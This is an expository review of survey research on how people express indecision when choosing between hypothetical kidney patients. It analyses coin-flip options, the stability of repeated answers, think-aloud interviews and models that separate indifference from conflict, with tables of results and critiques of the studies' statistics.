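Someone who wants cars to treat men and women equally has a definite preference about policy, and may want cars that don't do so kept off the road. But if a survey shows her a single crash that will kill either one man or one woman, her policy doesn't determine whom to save, and she may choose to save the woman out of slight sympathy. If she does so in a hundred such crashes, her answers amount to a policy of always killing the man, which she opposes.

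Flanigan and Si describe this problem in general terms. What equal treatment requires in one case can depend on what the rule does in others, so a person cannot fully express a concern for it by comparing two outcomes at a time. They prove that some such priorities cannot be detected from these comparisons, even by an analyst who suspects they exist. They suggest asking people directly for their priorities, both in their own words and through structured questions, and using the answers to interpret the comparisons.

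A person can also be undecided without wanting equal treatment. Suppose a visitor to the Moral Machine thinks a child's longer future and an old man's claim to protection both matter, but she can't weigh one against the other. Neither of the two available answers would suit her, nor would Bigman and Gray's third option, "treat their lives equally," because she doesn't think age is irrelevant. With that option added, she would still have to choose one of the first two or be counted as an egalitarian.

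A small improvement, such as a slightly better chance of survival for the old man, could help tell these people apart. The Moral Machine could not include this test because every character was either certain to live or certain to die.

A car that ignores age still has to hit one of the two people. It could stay on course, which always kills the person in front of it, or choose at random, which gives both a chance of surviving. Someone who wants equal treatment may accept both methods or only one. To find out, a survey would need separate questions about which attributes a car should ignore and what it should do when nothing else decides the case.

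## The kidney survey and five models of indecision

Freedman and colleagues required survey respondents to choose a patient from every pair. Four of those five researchers later worked on *Indecision Modeling*, for which McElfresh and colleagues asked nearly the same question but gave half of the participants the option of tossing a coin instead. They wanted to know why people choose to toss it, and whether they could use a formula to distinguish one reason from another.

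### Fifteen pairs of patients

The participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They read that two patients needed a kidney and only one kidney was available. The operation almost always succeeds, and whoever misses out stays on dialysis and will probably die within a year. The survey described each patient by age, number of dependent children and drinks per day before the diagnosis. (The main text of the paper speaks of drinks per week, which would make for much healthier patients.)

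Both groups in the first study saw the same fifteen pairs of patients. One group had to choose a patient each time, while the other could also answer "Flip a coin". The majority patient in a pair is the one who got more votes. The table shows the totals and four of the questions. The first three columns of numbers count the answers of the group that could flip a coin. The last three give the majority patient's share of the vote. The first of these leaves out the coin flips, the second counts each flip as half a vote for each patient, and the third is for the group that had to choose.

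| | Majority patient | Other patient | Coin | Flips dropped | Flips split | Forced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 questions | 581 | 74 | 275 | 89% | 77% | 83% |
| Question 1 | 31 | 5 | 26 | 86% | 71% | 63% |
| Question 4 | 40 | 13 | 9 | 75% | 72% | 70% |
| Question 10 | 22 | 5 | 35 | 81% | 64% | 90% |
| Question 13 | 29 | 4 | 29 | 88% | 70% | 92% |

The forced group cast 751 votes for majority patients and 149 for the others. These totals match the participant counts in the main text (62 and 60), not those in the appendix (60 and 59). The appendix also lists 2 coin flips for question 1, but the row adds up to 62 people and the column to 275 only if that number is 26.

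McElfresh and colleagues tested two hypotheses, that dropping the coin flips gives the same shares as forcing a choice and that splitting them does. A chi-squared test rejected both at the 1% level. That test treats all the answers as independent, although each person gave fifteen. Even on that assumption, the gaps are only about three standard errors wide, so the evidence would be a good deal weaker if each person's answers were moderately positively correlated.

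Only the second hypothesis tests whether undecided people choose at random when forced to choose. If they do, forcing them adds half of them to each side, just as splitting the flips does, and should bring the majority's share below the 89% found among the decided. So the first hypothesis should fail even if everyone who flipped the coin was indifferent. It could hold only if undecided people, once forced, divided in the same way as decided ones.

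The forced group's 83% lies between the two predictions. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 195 of the 275 coin flips (71%) would have become votes for the majority patient, so the undecided leaned the same way as everyone else, but less heavily.

On their conference poster, McElfresh and colleagues conclude that indecision did not mean that participants preferred both patients equally. That conclusion is stronger than their test supports. In Slovic's experiment, people who had made two gift packages equal in value still mostly picked the one that offered more of what they considered important. Someone might likewise think two patients have an equal claim to the kidney and, when pressed, name the younger one because she has no better way to choose. The study does show that undecided participants wouldn't pick at random if forced to choose, which is enough to make half-votes a poor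 substitute for forced answers.

The reversal in the sixteen-voter example did not occur among the real participants. Both groups favoured the same patient in all fifteen pairs, so any way of counting would have produced the same winners. But the margins differed a lot, which matters for predicting new cases from a fitted model. To reproduce the overall shares, the utility gap in a Bradley-Terry model must be 2.1 if the flips are dropped, 1.6 if the answers are forced and 1.2 if the flips are split.

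Forcing a choice also hides the difference between disagreement and indecision. In the forced group, questions 1 and 4 both look fairly close, with 63% and 70% choosing the majority patient. In the group that could toss a coin, question 4 still divided people, with 13 choosing the other patient and only 9 tossing. On question 1, only 5 chose the other patient, but 26 tossed. A policy-maker might want to hold a debate on question 4 and a lottery on question 1.

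### One drink a week

In their ethics statement, McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that A has three drinks a week and B has four. They report, without giving counts, that people overwhelmingly give A the kidney when they have to choose a patient, but that most would rather toss a coin when they can. Question 10 had the same pattern. In the group that had to choose, 90% named the same patient, but 35 of the 62 people who could toss a coin did so.

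They suggest that a forced survey could be biased against B and others who drink more than average. An allocation rule makes the bias worse. In the simulations by Freedman and colleagues, only the ranking of the patients mattered, so a rule built from forced answers would give A the kidney whenever the choice was between A and B, although most people wanted B to have an even chance.

People seem to notice the difference between three drinks and four but think it too small to decide who lives, so it would be odd to call A and B too similar to tell apart. A person may not want the extra drink to matter here but still use it when she needs some reason to choose.

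### Five rules for tossing a coin

McElfresh and colleagues turned several candidate causes of indecision into formulas. Each model assigns a value u to every patient and has a threshold λ (lambda). It gives a score to each of the three answers, adds Gumbel noise to the scores, and selects the answer with the highest total. The probability of an answer is then

P(answer) = exp(score of that answer) / (exp(score of i) + exp(score of j) + exp(score of the coin))

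This formula, known as softmax, extends the Bradley-Terry formula to three answers. The five models differ only in the scores they put into it. In the table, the gap is the size of the difference between the two values. The score for naming patient j is the score for naming patient i with i and j swapped.

| Model | The person tosses the coin when | Score for naming i | Score for the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
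| Min-delta | the two values are close | u(i) − u(j) | λ |
| Max-delta | the two values are far apart | u(i) − u(j) | 2 × gap − λ |
| Min-U | both values are below λ | u(i) | λ |
| Max-U | both values are above λ | u(i) | 2 × lower value − λ |
| Dom | neither patient is better on every feature by at least λ | i's advantage over j on i's least favourable feature | λ |

Min-delta is the familiar idea that people are indecisive when the options are nearly equal. In Min-U they are indecisive because both options are too poor, and in Max-U because both are too attractive. In Dom, short for "dominates", the cause is conflict between the features. In Max-delta, people toss a coin when one patient is much better than the other, which has no obvious psychological explanation. McElfresh and colleagues call this model counter-intuitive and say they included it for completeness.

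Suppose someone values the first patient at 2 and the second at 1.5, and her threshold is 1. The first patient is younger, which is worth 1.5 more, but drinks more, which is worth 1 less. The patients have the same number of children. The five models then give these scores.

| Model | First patient | Second patient | Coin | Answer without noise | Chance of a coin toss with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
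| Min-delta | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | Coin | 55% |
| Max-delta | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | First patient | 31% |
| Min-U | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | First patient | 19% |
| Max-U | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | First patient or coin | 38% |
| Dom | −1 | −1.5 | 1 | Coin | 82% |

Min-delta predicts a toss because the gap of 0.5 is smaller than the threshold. Max-delta predicts a choice for the same reason. Min-U also predicts a choice, since both patients are above the threshold and she can take the better one. Dom predicts a toss because each patient is worse than the other in some way.

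Max-U should also predict a toss, because both patients are above the threshold. The rule in the appendix gives that result, but the score printed in the main text produces a tie. With that score, the coin wins only if the lower value exceeds the threshold by more than the gap between the patients, and here the excess and the gap are both 0.5. If the patients were worth 10 and 2, the rule in the appendix would still have her toss the coin, but the printed scores would favor the first patient, with 10 against 3 for the coin.

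The appendix offers a proof that the rule and the scores agree, but for Max-U, McElfresh and colleagues use different scores in the proof than in the main text. In the proof, naming a patient scores the difference in value, and the coin scores the higher value minus λ. In the example, the two patients score 0.5 and −0.5 and the coin scores 1, so the coin wins. The discrepancy matters because Max-U is one of the models that later fits well. The main-text version is partly a model of closeness, since a wide gap in value makes the coin less likely. Its success would therefore not be clean evidence that people toss coins when both patients are very deserving.

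In all five models, a person can assign a number to every patient, and her indecision comes from something beyond those numbers, so none of the models allows for incomparable patients. McElfresh and colleagues link Min-delta to Chang's work on parity, but they seem to misread it. Options that are on a par need not be close in value, and a person may find them hard to rank even when she sees the differences between them clearly.

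The models also don't represent the wish to let someone else decide. McElfresh and colleagues say their results suggest that people sometimes toss a coin largely to avoid a difficult decision, and perhaps also to avoid responsibility. The models can show that people toss more often for some pairs than for others, but not that a person who tossed for a close pair was avoiding anything.

### Taking the coin away

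When the survey doesn't offer a coin toss, a person who would prefer one must still name a patient. McElfresh and colleagues assume she answers in two stages. First she draws an answer at random with the softmax probabilities, as if the coin were available. If she draws a patient, she names that patient. If she draws the coin, then with probability q she keeps drawing until she draws a patient, and otherwise she names either patient with equal probability.

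Under Min-delta, the person in the example would name the first patient 33% of the time, name the second 12%, and toss the coin 55%. If she always redraws, her forced answers keep the ratio of 33 to 12, so she names the first patient 73% of the time. If she always picks blindly, the 55% splits evenly, so she names the first patient 60% of the time. For a single person, redrawing therefore gives the same result as dropping the coin flips, and picking blindly gives the same result as splitting them. The first study's totals fall a little over halfway from the splitting result to the dropping result, which would correspond to a q of about 0.54 if everybody answered alike.

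The equation that is supposed to express this has q and 1 − q the wrong way round. According to the prose, the probability of naming the first patient is

q × P(first after redrawing) + (1 − q) × P(first after splitting)

The printed equation multiplies the second probability by q and the first by 1 − q. With q at 0.8, the prose gives 71% for the first patient in the example, and the equation gives 63%. This discrepancy doesn't affect how well the models fit, because the computer searches for the best q between 0 and 1 and would find 0.2 instead of 0.8. But it does change what the result means. Under the prose definition, a fitted value of 0.2 describes someone who mostly picks blindly, while under the equation it describes someone who mostly follows her leaning.

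The two-stage model can also be tried on the patients who differ by one drink. Suppose a person redraws every time, tosses the coin in just over half of cases when she can, and names the lighter drinker 90% of the time when she can't. Min-delta reproduces this with a gap of 1.1 and a threshold of 1.25. But that gap isn't small compared with the noise, or she would name the heavier drinker much more often. So if Min-delta is the right model for her, the threshold is how large a difference must be before she is willing to act on it, not the smallest difference she can detect.

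### Forty more pairs each

In the second study, each participant compared forty pairs of patients with random ages from 25 to 70, zero to two children and one to five drinks. McElfresh and colleagues hid a few extra pairs among these in which one patient was already dead, and excluded anyone who gave that patient the kidney. That left 132 people who could choose to flip a coin and 132 who couldn't. The second group saw the same sequences of pairs as the first.

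In each model, a patient's value is a weighted sum of age, drinks and children. For each participant, the study fitted the model to twenty of the forty answers, chosen at random, by trying many combinations of weights and thresholds and keeping the one that made those answers most probable. It then tested how well the fitted model predicted the other twenty. The study also compared the five models with a standard logit model, random guessing and a small neural network.

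Of the 132 people who could toss a coin, 26 never did, and McElfresh and colleagues removed them from this comparison because their answers can't show which explanation of indecision is right. That is reasonable, but the results therefore describe only people who toss coins at least sometimes. The excluded fifth may always have been decisive, in which case an ordinary model of strict preferences would fit them. Some may instead have been undecided but disliked the idea of a coin, as most of Keren and Teigen's students did.

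The table counts the people for whom each model predicted best. It also gives each model's median test score across people. A person's test score is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to their actual answers, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Best for, of 106 with a coin | Test score | Best for, of 132 forced | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-delta | 29 | −0.85 | 26 | −0.47 |
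| Max-delta | 11 | −0.90 | 31 | −0.47 |
| Min-U | 8 | −0.88 | 1 | −0.56 |
| Max-U | 22 | −0.83 | 1 | −0.55 |
| Dom | 0 | −0.95 | 2 | −0.58 |
| Logit | 5 | −0.90 | 4 | −0.55 |
| Random guessing | 1 | −1.10 | 6 | −0.69 |
| Neural network | 30 | −1.15 | 61 | −0.49 |

(The text of the paper says that the ranking used the training answers. The caption says it used the test answers, and the caption must be right, because the neural network fitted the training answers almost perfectly and would otherwise have come first for nearly everybody.)

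These scores are close together. A score of −0.85 means that Min-delta typically assigned a probability of about 43% to the answer a person chose, compared with 41% for Logit and 33% for guessing. In the forced group, the figures are 63%, 58% and 50%.

McElfresh and colleagues conclude that different models suit different people and that nobody should assume everyone tosses coins for the same reason. They may well be right, but the counts are weak evidence for it. Going by the typical scores of Min-delta and Max-U, one model makes a person's twenty answers only about one and a half times as probable as the other does, and a single answer can reverse their order. Even if everyone followed the same rule, with twenty noisy answers each, different models would rank first for different people. A better test would be to ask the same people another hundred questions and check whether Min-delta still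 ranked first for those it had fit best before.

Dom did badly, although conflict between features was the explanation with the most support in psychology. Part of the reason is that a strict version of Dom predicts too many coin tosses. In randomly drawn pairs, one patient is younger, drinks less and has more children than the other only about 13% of the time. With a threshold just above zero and little noise, Dom would therefore predict a coin toss for nearly nine pairs in ten, whereas people in the first study tossed the coin for three in ten. A negative threshold makes Dom less strict, but it then compares patients only by their worst disadvantages. Dom also predicted worse than Logit in the forced group, where nobody could toss a coin, so at least some of its failure has nothing to do with why people hesitate. McElfresh and colleagues call Dom one example of a conflict model, and its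 failure is only weak evidence against others of its kind.

The neural network had several hundred parameters and only twenty answers to learn them from. It fit those twenty very well, giving the typical answer a probability of 96% when flipping a coin was an option. On the next twenty, it did slightly worse than guessing for the median person, a sign of overfitting. It was still the best model for 30 people, and for 61 in the forced group, perhaps because their answers followed a simple pattern it could learn quickly.

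### Two opposite theories with the same score

Min-delta and Max-delta are opposite models of when people hesitate, yet both score −0.47 in the forced group. Together they account for 57 of the first places there and 110 of the 132 second places. Forced answers evidently don't reveal whether a person hesitates over close pairs or lopsided ones.

McElfresh and colleagues interpret both models' lead over Logit as a sign that people use an indecision rule even when they have to choose. Another possible explanation is that the models scale differences in value differently. In Min-delta and Max-delta, the scores for the two patients differ by twice the gap in value, while in Min-U and Max-U they differ by the gap itself, as in a standard logit model. For patients worth 2 and 1.5, a person who chooses a patient picks the higher-valued one 73% of the time under the first two models and 62% under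 the others. Doubling the weights in the other models would compensate for this, but the search only covered weights between −1 and 1.

The forced group's scores fit this explanation closely. Both models with the doubled gap score −0.47, and the three with the single gap score −0.55 or −0.56. It could also explain why Max-U did well when people had a coin and badly when they didn't. McElfresh and colleagues were puzzled by this and suggest that people may use Max-U only when a coin is available, or that their two-stage model of forced answers is wrong. Perhaps Max-U couldn't make the strict answers decisive enough. Refitting the models with wider limits on the weights would test this, and it would be quick because the code and the answers are public.

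This objection applies less to the group that had a coin, because Max-U had the best typical score there without a doubled gap. Max-delta only matched Logit's typical score of −0.90 in that group. The paper claims that Min-delta and Max-delta both beat Logit in both groups, which is true for the number of first places but not for Max-delta's typical score.

The fitted weights are much more stable than the explanations for indecision. In every model and in both groups, people on the whole favoured patients who were younger, drank less and had more children, by similar amounts. A researcher could use almost any of these models to learn what people value in a kidney patient, but twenty answers per person are far too few to determine why people choose to toss a coin.

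### Predicting a group

A hospital would be more interested in modeling the views of a group than in a separate model for each person. McElfresh and colleagues tested group models in two situations. In the first, a model learns from some of the answers given by 20 representatives and predicts their other answers, as it might for a panel of doctors. In the second, it learns from 100 people who represent a whole population and predicts the answers of everyone in the study, including people whose answers it was not trained on.

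They refitted the single models as if the whole group were one person and added three mixtures. VMixture picks a random member of the group and uses that person's fitted model. 2-Mixture has two submodels, each with its own weights, threshold and rule, and chooses between them with fixed probabilities. The third mixture also has two submodels, both of which follow Min-delta.

| Model | 20 people, coin | 20 people, forced | Population, coin | Population, forced |
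|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-Mixture | −0.86 | −0.47 | −0.88 | −0.52 |
| Two Min-deltas | −0.88 | −0.47 | −0.88 | −0.52 |
| VMixture | −0.90 | −0.51 | −0.94 | −0.56 |
| Min-delta | −0.90 | −0.48 | −0.87 | −0.53 |
| Max-delta | −0.90 | −0.46 | −0.95 | −0.52 |
| Max-U | −0.86 | −0.54 | −0.94 | −0.57 |
| Dom | −1.07 | −0.58 | −1.06 | −0.60 |
| Logit | −0.88 | −0.54 | −0.94 | −0.56 |
| Neural network | −1.55 | −0.85 | −0.77 | −0.51 |

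VMixture is the only mixture that fits a separate model to each person, and it didn't do especially well. With so few answers per person, the individual models are probably too rough for averaging them to help. 2-Mixture was among the better models in all four columns, but it hardly improved on the best single model. McElfresh and colleagues write that the mixtures beat the single models for the population, but Min-delta alone did slightly better than all three mixtures when people had the option to flip a coin.

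Min-delta's advantage also depends on the group. It beat Logit by 0.07 in the population with a coin, but Logit was ahead by 0.02 among the 20 representatives. The gap between Logit and the two delta models appears again in the forced columns.

With 100 people to learn from, the neural network overfitted less and came first in both population columns. When people had a coin, it gave their answers a typical probability of 46%, against 42% for Min-delta. McElfresh and colleagues point out that the network offers no insight into how people decide, but its lead shows that the answers contain regularities that the simple models miss. For instance, the weighted sum counts the step from 25 to 35 years as much as the step from 60 to 70, and people may not.

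All of these models predict what a random member of the group would answer next, but they don't determine who should get the kidney. If a model predicts that 40% of people would name the first patient, 20% the second and 40% would toss a coin, a hospital still has to decide whether to give the kidney to the first patient, who would be named more often, or hold a lottery. McElfresh and colleagues leave open what outcome would be best for a group of undecided people.

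### One button for every reason

In both studies, participants could avoid choosing only by pressing "Flip a coin." A person might press it because she thought a lottery was fair, couldn't compare the patients or would rather leave the decision to the doctors. McElfresh and colleagues tried to infer the reason from when participants pressed it, which works only if different reasons produce different patterns. Someone who flips the coin for close pairs because a lottery seems fair between near-equals would produce the same pattern as someone who flips it because she can't see much difference between them.

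The simplest remedy is to ask people why they are undecided, which McElfresh and colleagues' poster lists as a question for future work. One could then check whether people who say the patients seemed equal fit Min-delta, and whether those who say both deserved the kidney fit Max-U. Another remedy is to reword the third answer. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes doing this with language models, which could pick answers such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" instead of the coin flip.

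The patients were also imaginary, so neither a coin toss nor a careless choice had consequences for anyone. Running this survey with real kidneys would be unethical, but some of the same questions can be studied in tasks where the right answer is known and money depends on the answer given. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, did this by asking people to judge which of two lines was longer. In one treatment participants had to pick a line, and in another they could also say they were indifferent and leave the choice to a computerised coin flip. One line was always longer, and the experimenters knew exactly by how much. In the kidney survey, by contrast, the gap between two patients is estimated from the same twenty answers that the model is meant to explain.

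## Undecided people who are forced to answer

Even when participants are forced to answer, researchers can check how firm the answers are by asking the same questions again on another day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) did this with the kidney question in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Participants had to choose one of two patients every time, without the option of a coin toss, and they saw some of the same pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

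### The same patients in ten sessions

Boerstler and colleagues recruited paid participants through the website Prolific for a small study and then a larger one, with 60 questions per session. In the larger study, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their number of elderly dependents, their time spent waiting, the hours per week they could work afterwards, and their level of obesity.

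Most patients were random combinations of these features, but six pairs appeared in every session, twice per session in the larger study. Boerstler and colleagues swapped the two patients' sides and shuffled the order of the features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. They expected almost everybody to agree about three of the pairs and people to be divided over the other three. They measured the stability of each person's answers to a pair as the percentage that favoured the patient she chose more often. This ranges from 50% to 100%, where 100% means she never changed her answer.

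| Repeated pair in the larger study | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three uncontroversial pairs | 99.2% to 99.7% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| First controversial pair | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Second controversial pair | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Third controversial pair | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Of the 82 people who began the larger study, these results cover the 52 who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers. People who stick with such a long task may be more careful than most. In the smaller study, with 19 such people, only one pair really divided them, and its stability was 89.7%. So on the pairs that divided people, between 10 and 14% of answers went against the person's own usual choice. (The abstract says 10 to 18%, but the highest figure in the tables is 14%.)

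Even with a stability of 86%, two answers from the same person to the same controversial question would have disagreed about one time in five, given how much the participants varied. Researchers who ask the question only once can't tell which of the two answers they got.

But few participants answered as if tossing a coin. Someone who tossed a coin twenty times for the same pair would score about 59% on average, because one side usually comes out ahead by chance, and nearly nine in ten such people would score below 70%. On each controversial pair, only eight or nine participants scored below 70%. Between 15 and 23 never changed their answer, and the rest sometimes did but clearly favored one side.

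This helps to interpret the 53 to 47 split on the second controversial pair, which came mostly from people disagreeing with one another rather than repeatedly changing their minds. A single Bradley-Terry model for the whole group would represent the two patients as nearly tied, although they weren't for most individuals. Boerstler and colleagues add that such a thin majority is hard to trust when individual answers are this unstable.

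### Why the answers changed

Boerstler and colleagues tested three explanations, starting with haste. If people changed their answers because they weren't paying attention, the answers that went against their usual choice should have been quick, but they were slow. On the second controversial pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others. Slips of the finger don't explain much either, because participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of cases.

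The number of differences between the patients does not seem to be the main reason people wavered. One uncontroversial pair and all three controversial pairs differed on five features, yet stability was 99% for the first and 86 to 88% for the others. In the uncontroversial pair, almost all the differences favoured one patient, who would gain 15 more years, had two more dependents, had waited longer and was a healthier weight. The other was ahead only on working hours. In the second controversial pair, one patient had a dependent and had waited two years longer, while the other would gain ten more years of life and could work more. In the other two controversial pairs, important features also favoured different patients. Six pairs are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that people wavered because features conflicted.

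The third explanation was that some decisions were close calls. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant and used it to score both patients in each repeated pair. On the controversial pairs, people's answers were more stable when the gap between the two scores was wider, with a correlation of 0.43. The researchers consider this the best supported of their three explanations, but say they have no causal evidence for any of them.

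The support is partly circular because each person's weights were fitted to all her answers, including those to the repeated pairs, which made up 12 of the 60 answers in every session. If she chose each patient in a pair half the time, those answers pulled the fitted scores together. Fitting the weights only to the other pairs would avoid this, but it still wouldn't separate a close call from a conflict, since a Bradley-Terry model represents both as a small gap in scores.

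Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether people's whole way of deciding changed from one session to the next. They trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, using a type of model that combines many decision trees, the models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of pairs. Part of the disagreement arose because each model had only about 60 answers to learn from. Models trained on different sessions of a simulated respondent, who applied one fixed rule without error, still agreed on only 89% of pairs.

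They conclude that people change their decision process from one session to the next. That may be so, but the invented respondent never made a mistake, so a person who kept to one rule and sometimes misapplied it would also score below 89%.

They were also surprised that models of different people agreed on 73% of pairs, almost as often as models of the same person. But the models of different people were each trained on all of a person's sessions, while the models of the same person were each trained on one session. More data makes a model more stable, so the comparison probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others.

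### Thinking aloud about the same patients

Repeated answers show that people waver, but not what they are thinking. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public, who talked through three pairs of kidney patients. The first pair set two features that the participant had called relevant against each other. The second and third pairs had made people waver in the stability study, and they also divided the interviewees, by 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

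In the third pair, one patient had a dependent and would gain 10 years, while the other had no dependents and would gain 20. One participant called it a really difficult choice and said that "in a spot of indecisiveness" they chose the patient who would gain more years. Another thought the pluses and minuses cancelled out and chose the patient with the dependent, who had waited longer. A third also chose the patient with the dependent, but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

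Eight participants made hard choices by relying on one prominent feature, much as Slovic's subjects did with their gift packages. Four gave each patient points, and one of them had a tie on the third pair and fell back on the most important feature. Some participants would have preferred not to trust their own judgment. One liked the idea of a computer doing the sums because there would be no need to feel guilty, and a few worried about their own biases, such as a parent's sympathy for patients with children.

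Keswani and colleagues reported that 6 of the 20 participants expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgments, and that 4 changed an opinion during the interview, for instance on whether dependents should matter. Flanigan and Si later searched the same transcripts, by hand and with a language model, for back-and-forth reasoning, hedging, self-correction, explicit statements of difficulty, and discomfort with choosing. They found at least one of these signs in 18 of the 20 participants, and 8 of them showed such signs on at least two of the three pairs.

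The two counts differ so much because the second used a much broader standard. People hedge and correct themselves whenever they think aloud, even about easy choices, and every pair in the interviews was chosen because it was likely to be hard. The figure of 18 therefore doesn't mean that nine people in ten would be undecided in an ordinary survey. Including a few easy pairs in the same interviews would have shown how much of the hedging was just the way people talk.

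### A separate total for each side

Flanigan and Si's model, illustrated earlier by the sandwich and trolley examples, keeps the reasons for each option separate. A person has several priorities, with weights that add up to 1. Each priority supports whichever option does better by its standard. The strength of that support is the priority's weight times the size of the difference between the options, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

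Adding up the support for the first option gives s+, and adding up the support for the second gives s−. Two further quantities follow from these:

- r = s+ + s−, the total strength of her reasons
- k = s+ − s−, the balance between them

She is indifferent if r is below a first threshold. If r reaches that threshold but the size of k is less than a second threshold times r, she is in conflict. Otherwise she chooses the side with more support.

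Suppose a woman cares only about how many years of life a patient would gain, with a weight of 0.6, and how many years the patient has waited, with a weight of 0.4. The largest possible differences are 24 years of life and 8 years of waiting, so each extra year of life counts for 0.025 and each extra year of waiting for 0.05. In the table, both thresholds are 0.25, and the first patient would always gain more years of life, while the second has always waited longer.

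| Extra years of life for the first | Extra years waited by the second | s+ | s− | r | k | Balance needed | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.18 | Decides for the first |
| 18 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.21 | Conflict |
| 4 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | (r is too low) | Indifference |

The balance is 0.05 in both of the last two rows, so a Bradley-Terry model with the noise level from Flanigan and Si's simulations predicts that she would name the first patient 62% of the time in either case. Their own model predicts that in the second row she would report conflict 77% of the time, name the first patient 16% of the time and the second 7%.

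With a conflict threshold of 0.25, she can decide only if one side has at least five-thirds as much support as the other. The difference in support she needs therefore grows with the strength of her reasons, whereas in the Min-delta model of the kidney survey it is fixed. The threshold also means that she can remain torn after a small improvement to one option. If the first patient in the second row stood to gain 24 more years instead of 18, the totals would be 0.60 and 0.40, and she would still be torn.

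"Indifference" has an unusual meaning in Flanigan and Si's model, because a small improvement to one option needn't end it. Someone choosing between two patients can think the first has slightly more in his favour and still be indifferent, because too little is at stake for her to care. An extra year of life for one patient wouldn't change that.

### What forced answers do to the learned rule

Flanigan and Si used simulated people to test what happens when someone who is conflicted or indifferent has to choose anyway. Each decision was among five candidates with five random features. They drew 40 sets of feature weights, most of which made one or two features far more important than the others. They then used a learning algorithm to estimate each set of weights from forced comparisons. The algorithm selected each question by how informative its answer was expected to be, and assumed that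 every answer came from a Bradley-Terry model.

When a simulated person could decide, her answers fitted that assumption. When she couldn't, with both thresholds at 0.25, she tossed a fair coin, followed the most important of her priorities that could settle the matter alone, or named the candidate most similar to herself. The last two methods resemble what some interviewees did or worried about doing.

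The errors in the learned weights were 14 to 24% of the largest possible error. For example, if the true weights of the woman in the table are 0.6 and 0.4 and the algorithm learns 0.75 and 0.25, the two errors of 0.15 add up to 0.30, which is 15% of the maximum of 2. Flanigan and Si also measured regret, the value lost by following the learned weights instead of the true ones. They report average regret as a share of the typical gap between the best and worst of five random candidates. They report worst-case regret, the largest possible loss in a single decision, as a share of the largest possible gap.

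| How she resolves indecision | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows her top priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favours similarity to herself | 2.6% | 39% |

Slightly wrong weights often still lead to the right choice, because one of five random candidates is usually well ahead on the features that matter. When they lead to a different choice, that candidate is usually nearly as good, so the average regret is small.

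The worst case is a pair of patients who differ exactly where the learned weights are wrong. Suppose the woman in the table resolves her conflicts by looking at years of life, so the algorithm learns 0.75 and 0.25. One patient has waited eight years longer, and the other would gain slightly more than eight extra years of life. Her true weights give 0.40 to the longer wait and about 0.20 to the extra years, so the right choice is clear to her. The learned weights give about 0.25 to each, and the patient who would gain more years wins narrowly. This choice loses a fifth of the largest possible difference in value. Her answers to the cases she found difficult have led the algorithm to get an easy one wrong.

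The three habits rank differently on the two measures because they distort the weights in different directions. Following the top priority gave the most important feature too much weight in 38 of the 40 runs, by 0.13 on average, but the errors favoured something the person cares about. Flipping a coin has no such bias, so it did less harm on average. In any one run, though, its random errors could give an important feature too little weight, so its worst case was slightly worse than that of following the top priority. Choosing by similarity to oneself did the most harm on both measures because a person's own features may be unrelated to her priorities.

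The low averages are not very reassuring for kidney allocation, because they depend on random candidates, many of whom are easy to rank. Among real patients, the features may be linked. For example, if older patients, who stand to gain fewer years, had usually waited longer, more decisions would require weighing one feature against another.

One could also object to measuring errors by regret, which takes the weighted sum of a person's priorities as the correct answer even where she is torn between the options. Flanigan and Si are careful not to claim that she most prefers the rule with the highest sum. But the objection doesn't apply to the worst errors, at least in the example of the two patients, because she would have been sure of her answer.

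Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating important questions to see whether the answers are stable. Repetition would expose someone who tosses a coin, but not someone with either of the other two habits, who would resolve the same conflict the same way every time. So a person whose answers never change may still have no preference.

### Accepting "undecided" as an answer

Flanigan and Si next let the simulated people report that they were undecided. Some algorithms learned from these reports, while another discarded them and used only the decisive answers. For comparison, one more algorithm received ideal forced answers from people who behaved exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes, even when torn. The table gives the results with both thresholds at 0.4, where a person in conflict can decide only if one side has more than twice as much support as the other.

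| What the algorithm receives | Weight error after 100 questions (maximum 2) | Average regret after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive and undecided answers | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Ideal forced answers | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Decisive answers only, undecided ones dropped | 0.34 | 1.8% |

The algorithm that learned from undecided answers needed about 25 questions to bring the weight error below 0.05. Flanigan and Si think that people will tolerate a few tens of questions but not hundreds, so the number needed could determine whether a survey is practical. Ideal forced answers worked better only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about nearly everything, which is also when it is hardest to believe that anybody would give them.

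An algorithm can learn more from "I can't decide" than from a decision, because indecision puts both a lower and an upper limit on the possible weights. Take the second row of the earlier table, with 18 more years of life against 8 more years of waiting, and suppose nothing is known about how the woman divides her weight between the two. If she has to choose, and answers without any noise, naming the first patient shows only that her weight on years of life is between 0.57 and 1. If she says she is torn, that weight must lie between 0.44 and 0.69, a range little more than half as wide.

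Noise makes the forced answer even less useful. A person who would name the first patient 62% of the time and the second 38% reveals very little by naming either one once. Boerstler and colleagues had noticed the same difficulty in their data. Close cases reveal the most about where a person's preference switches, but her forced answers are least stable in those cases. If she can answer that she is undecided, she can show that the case is close without having to pick a side.

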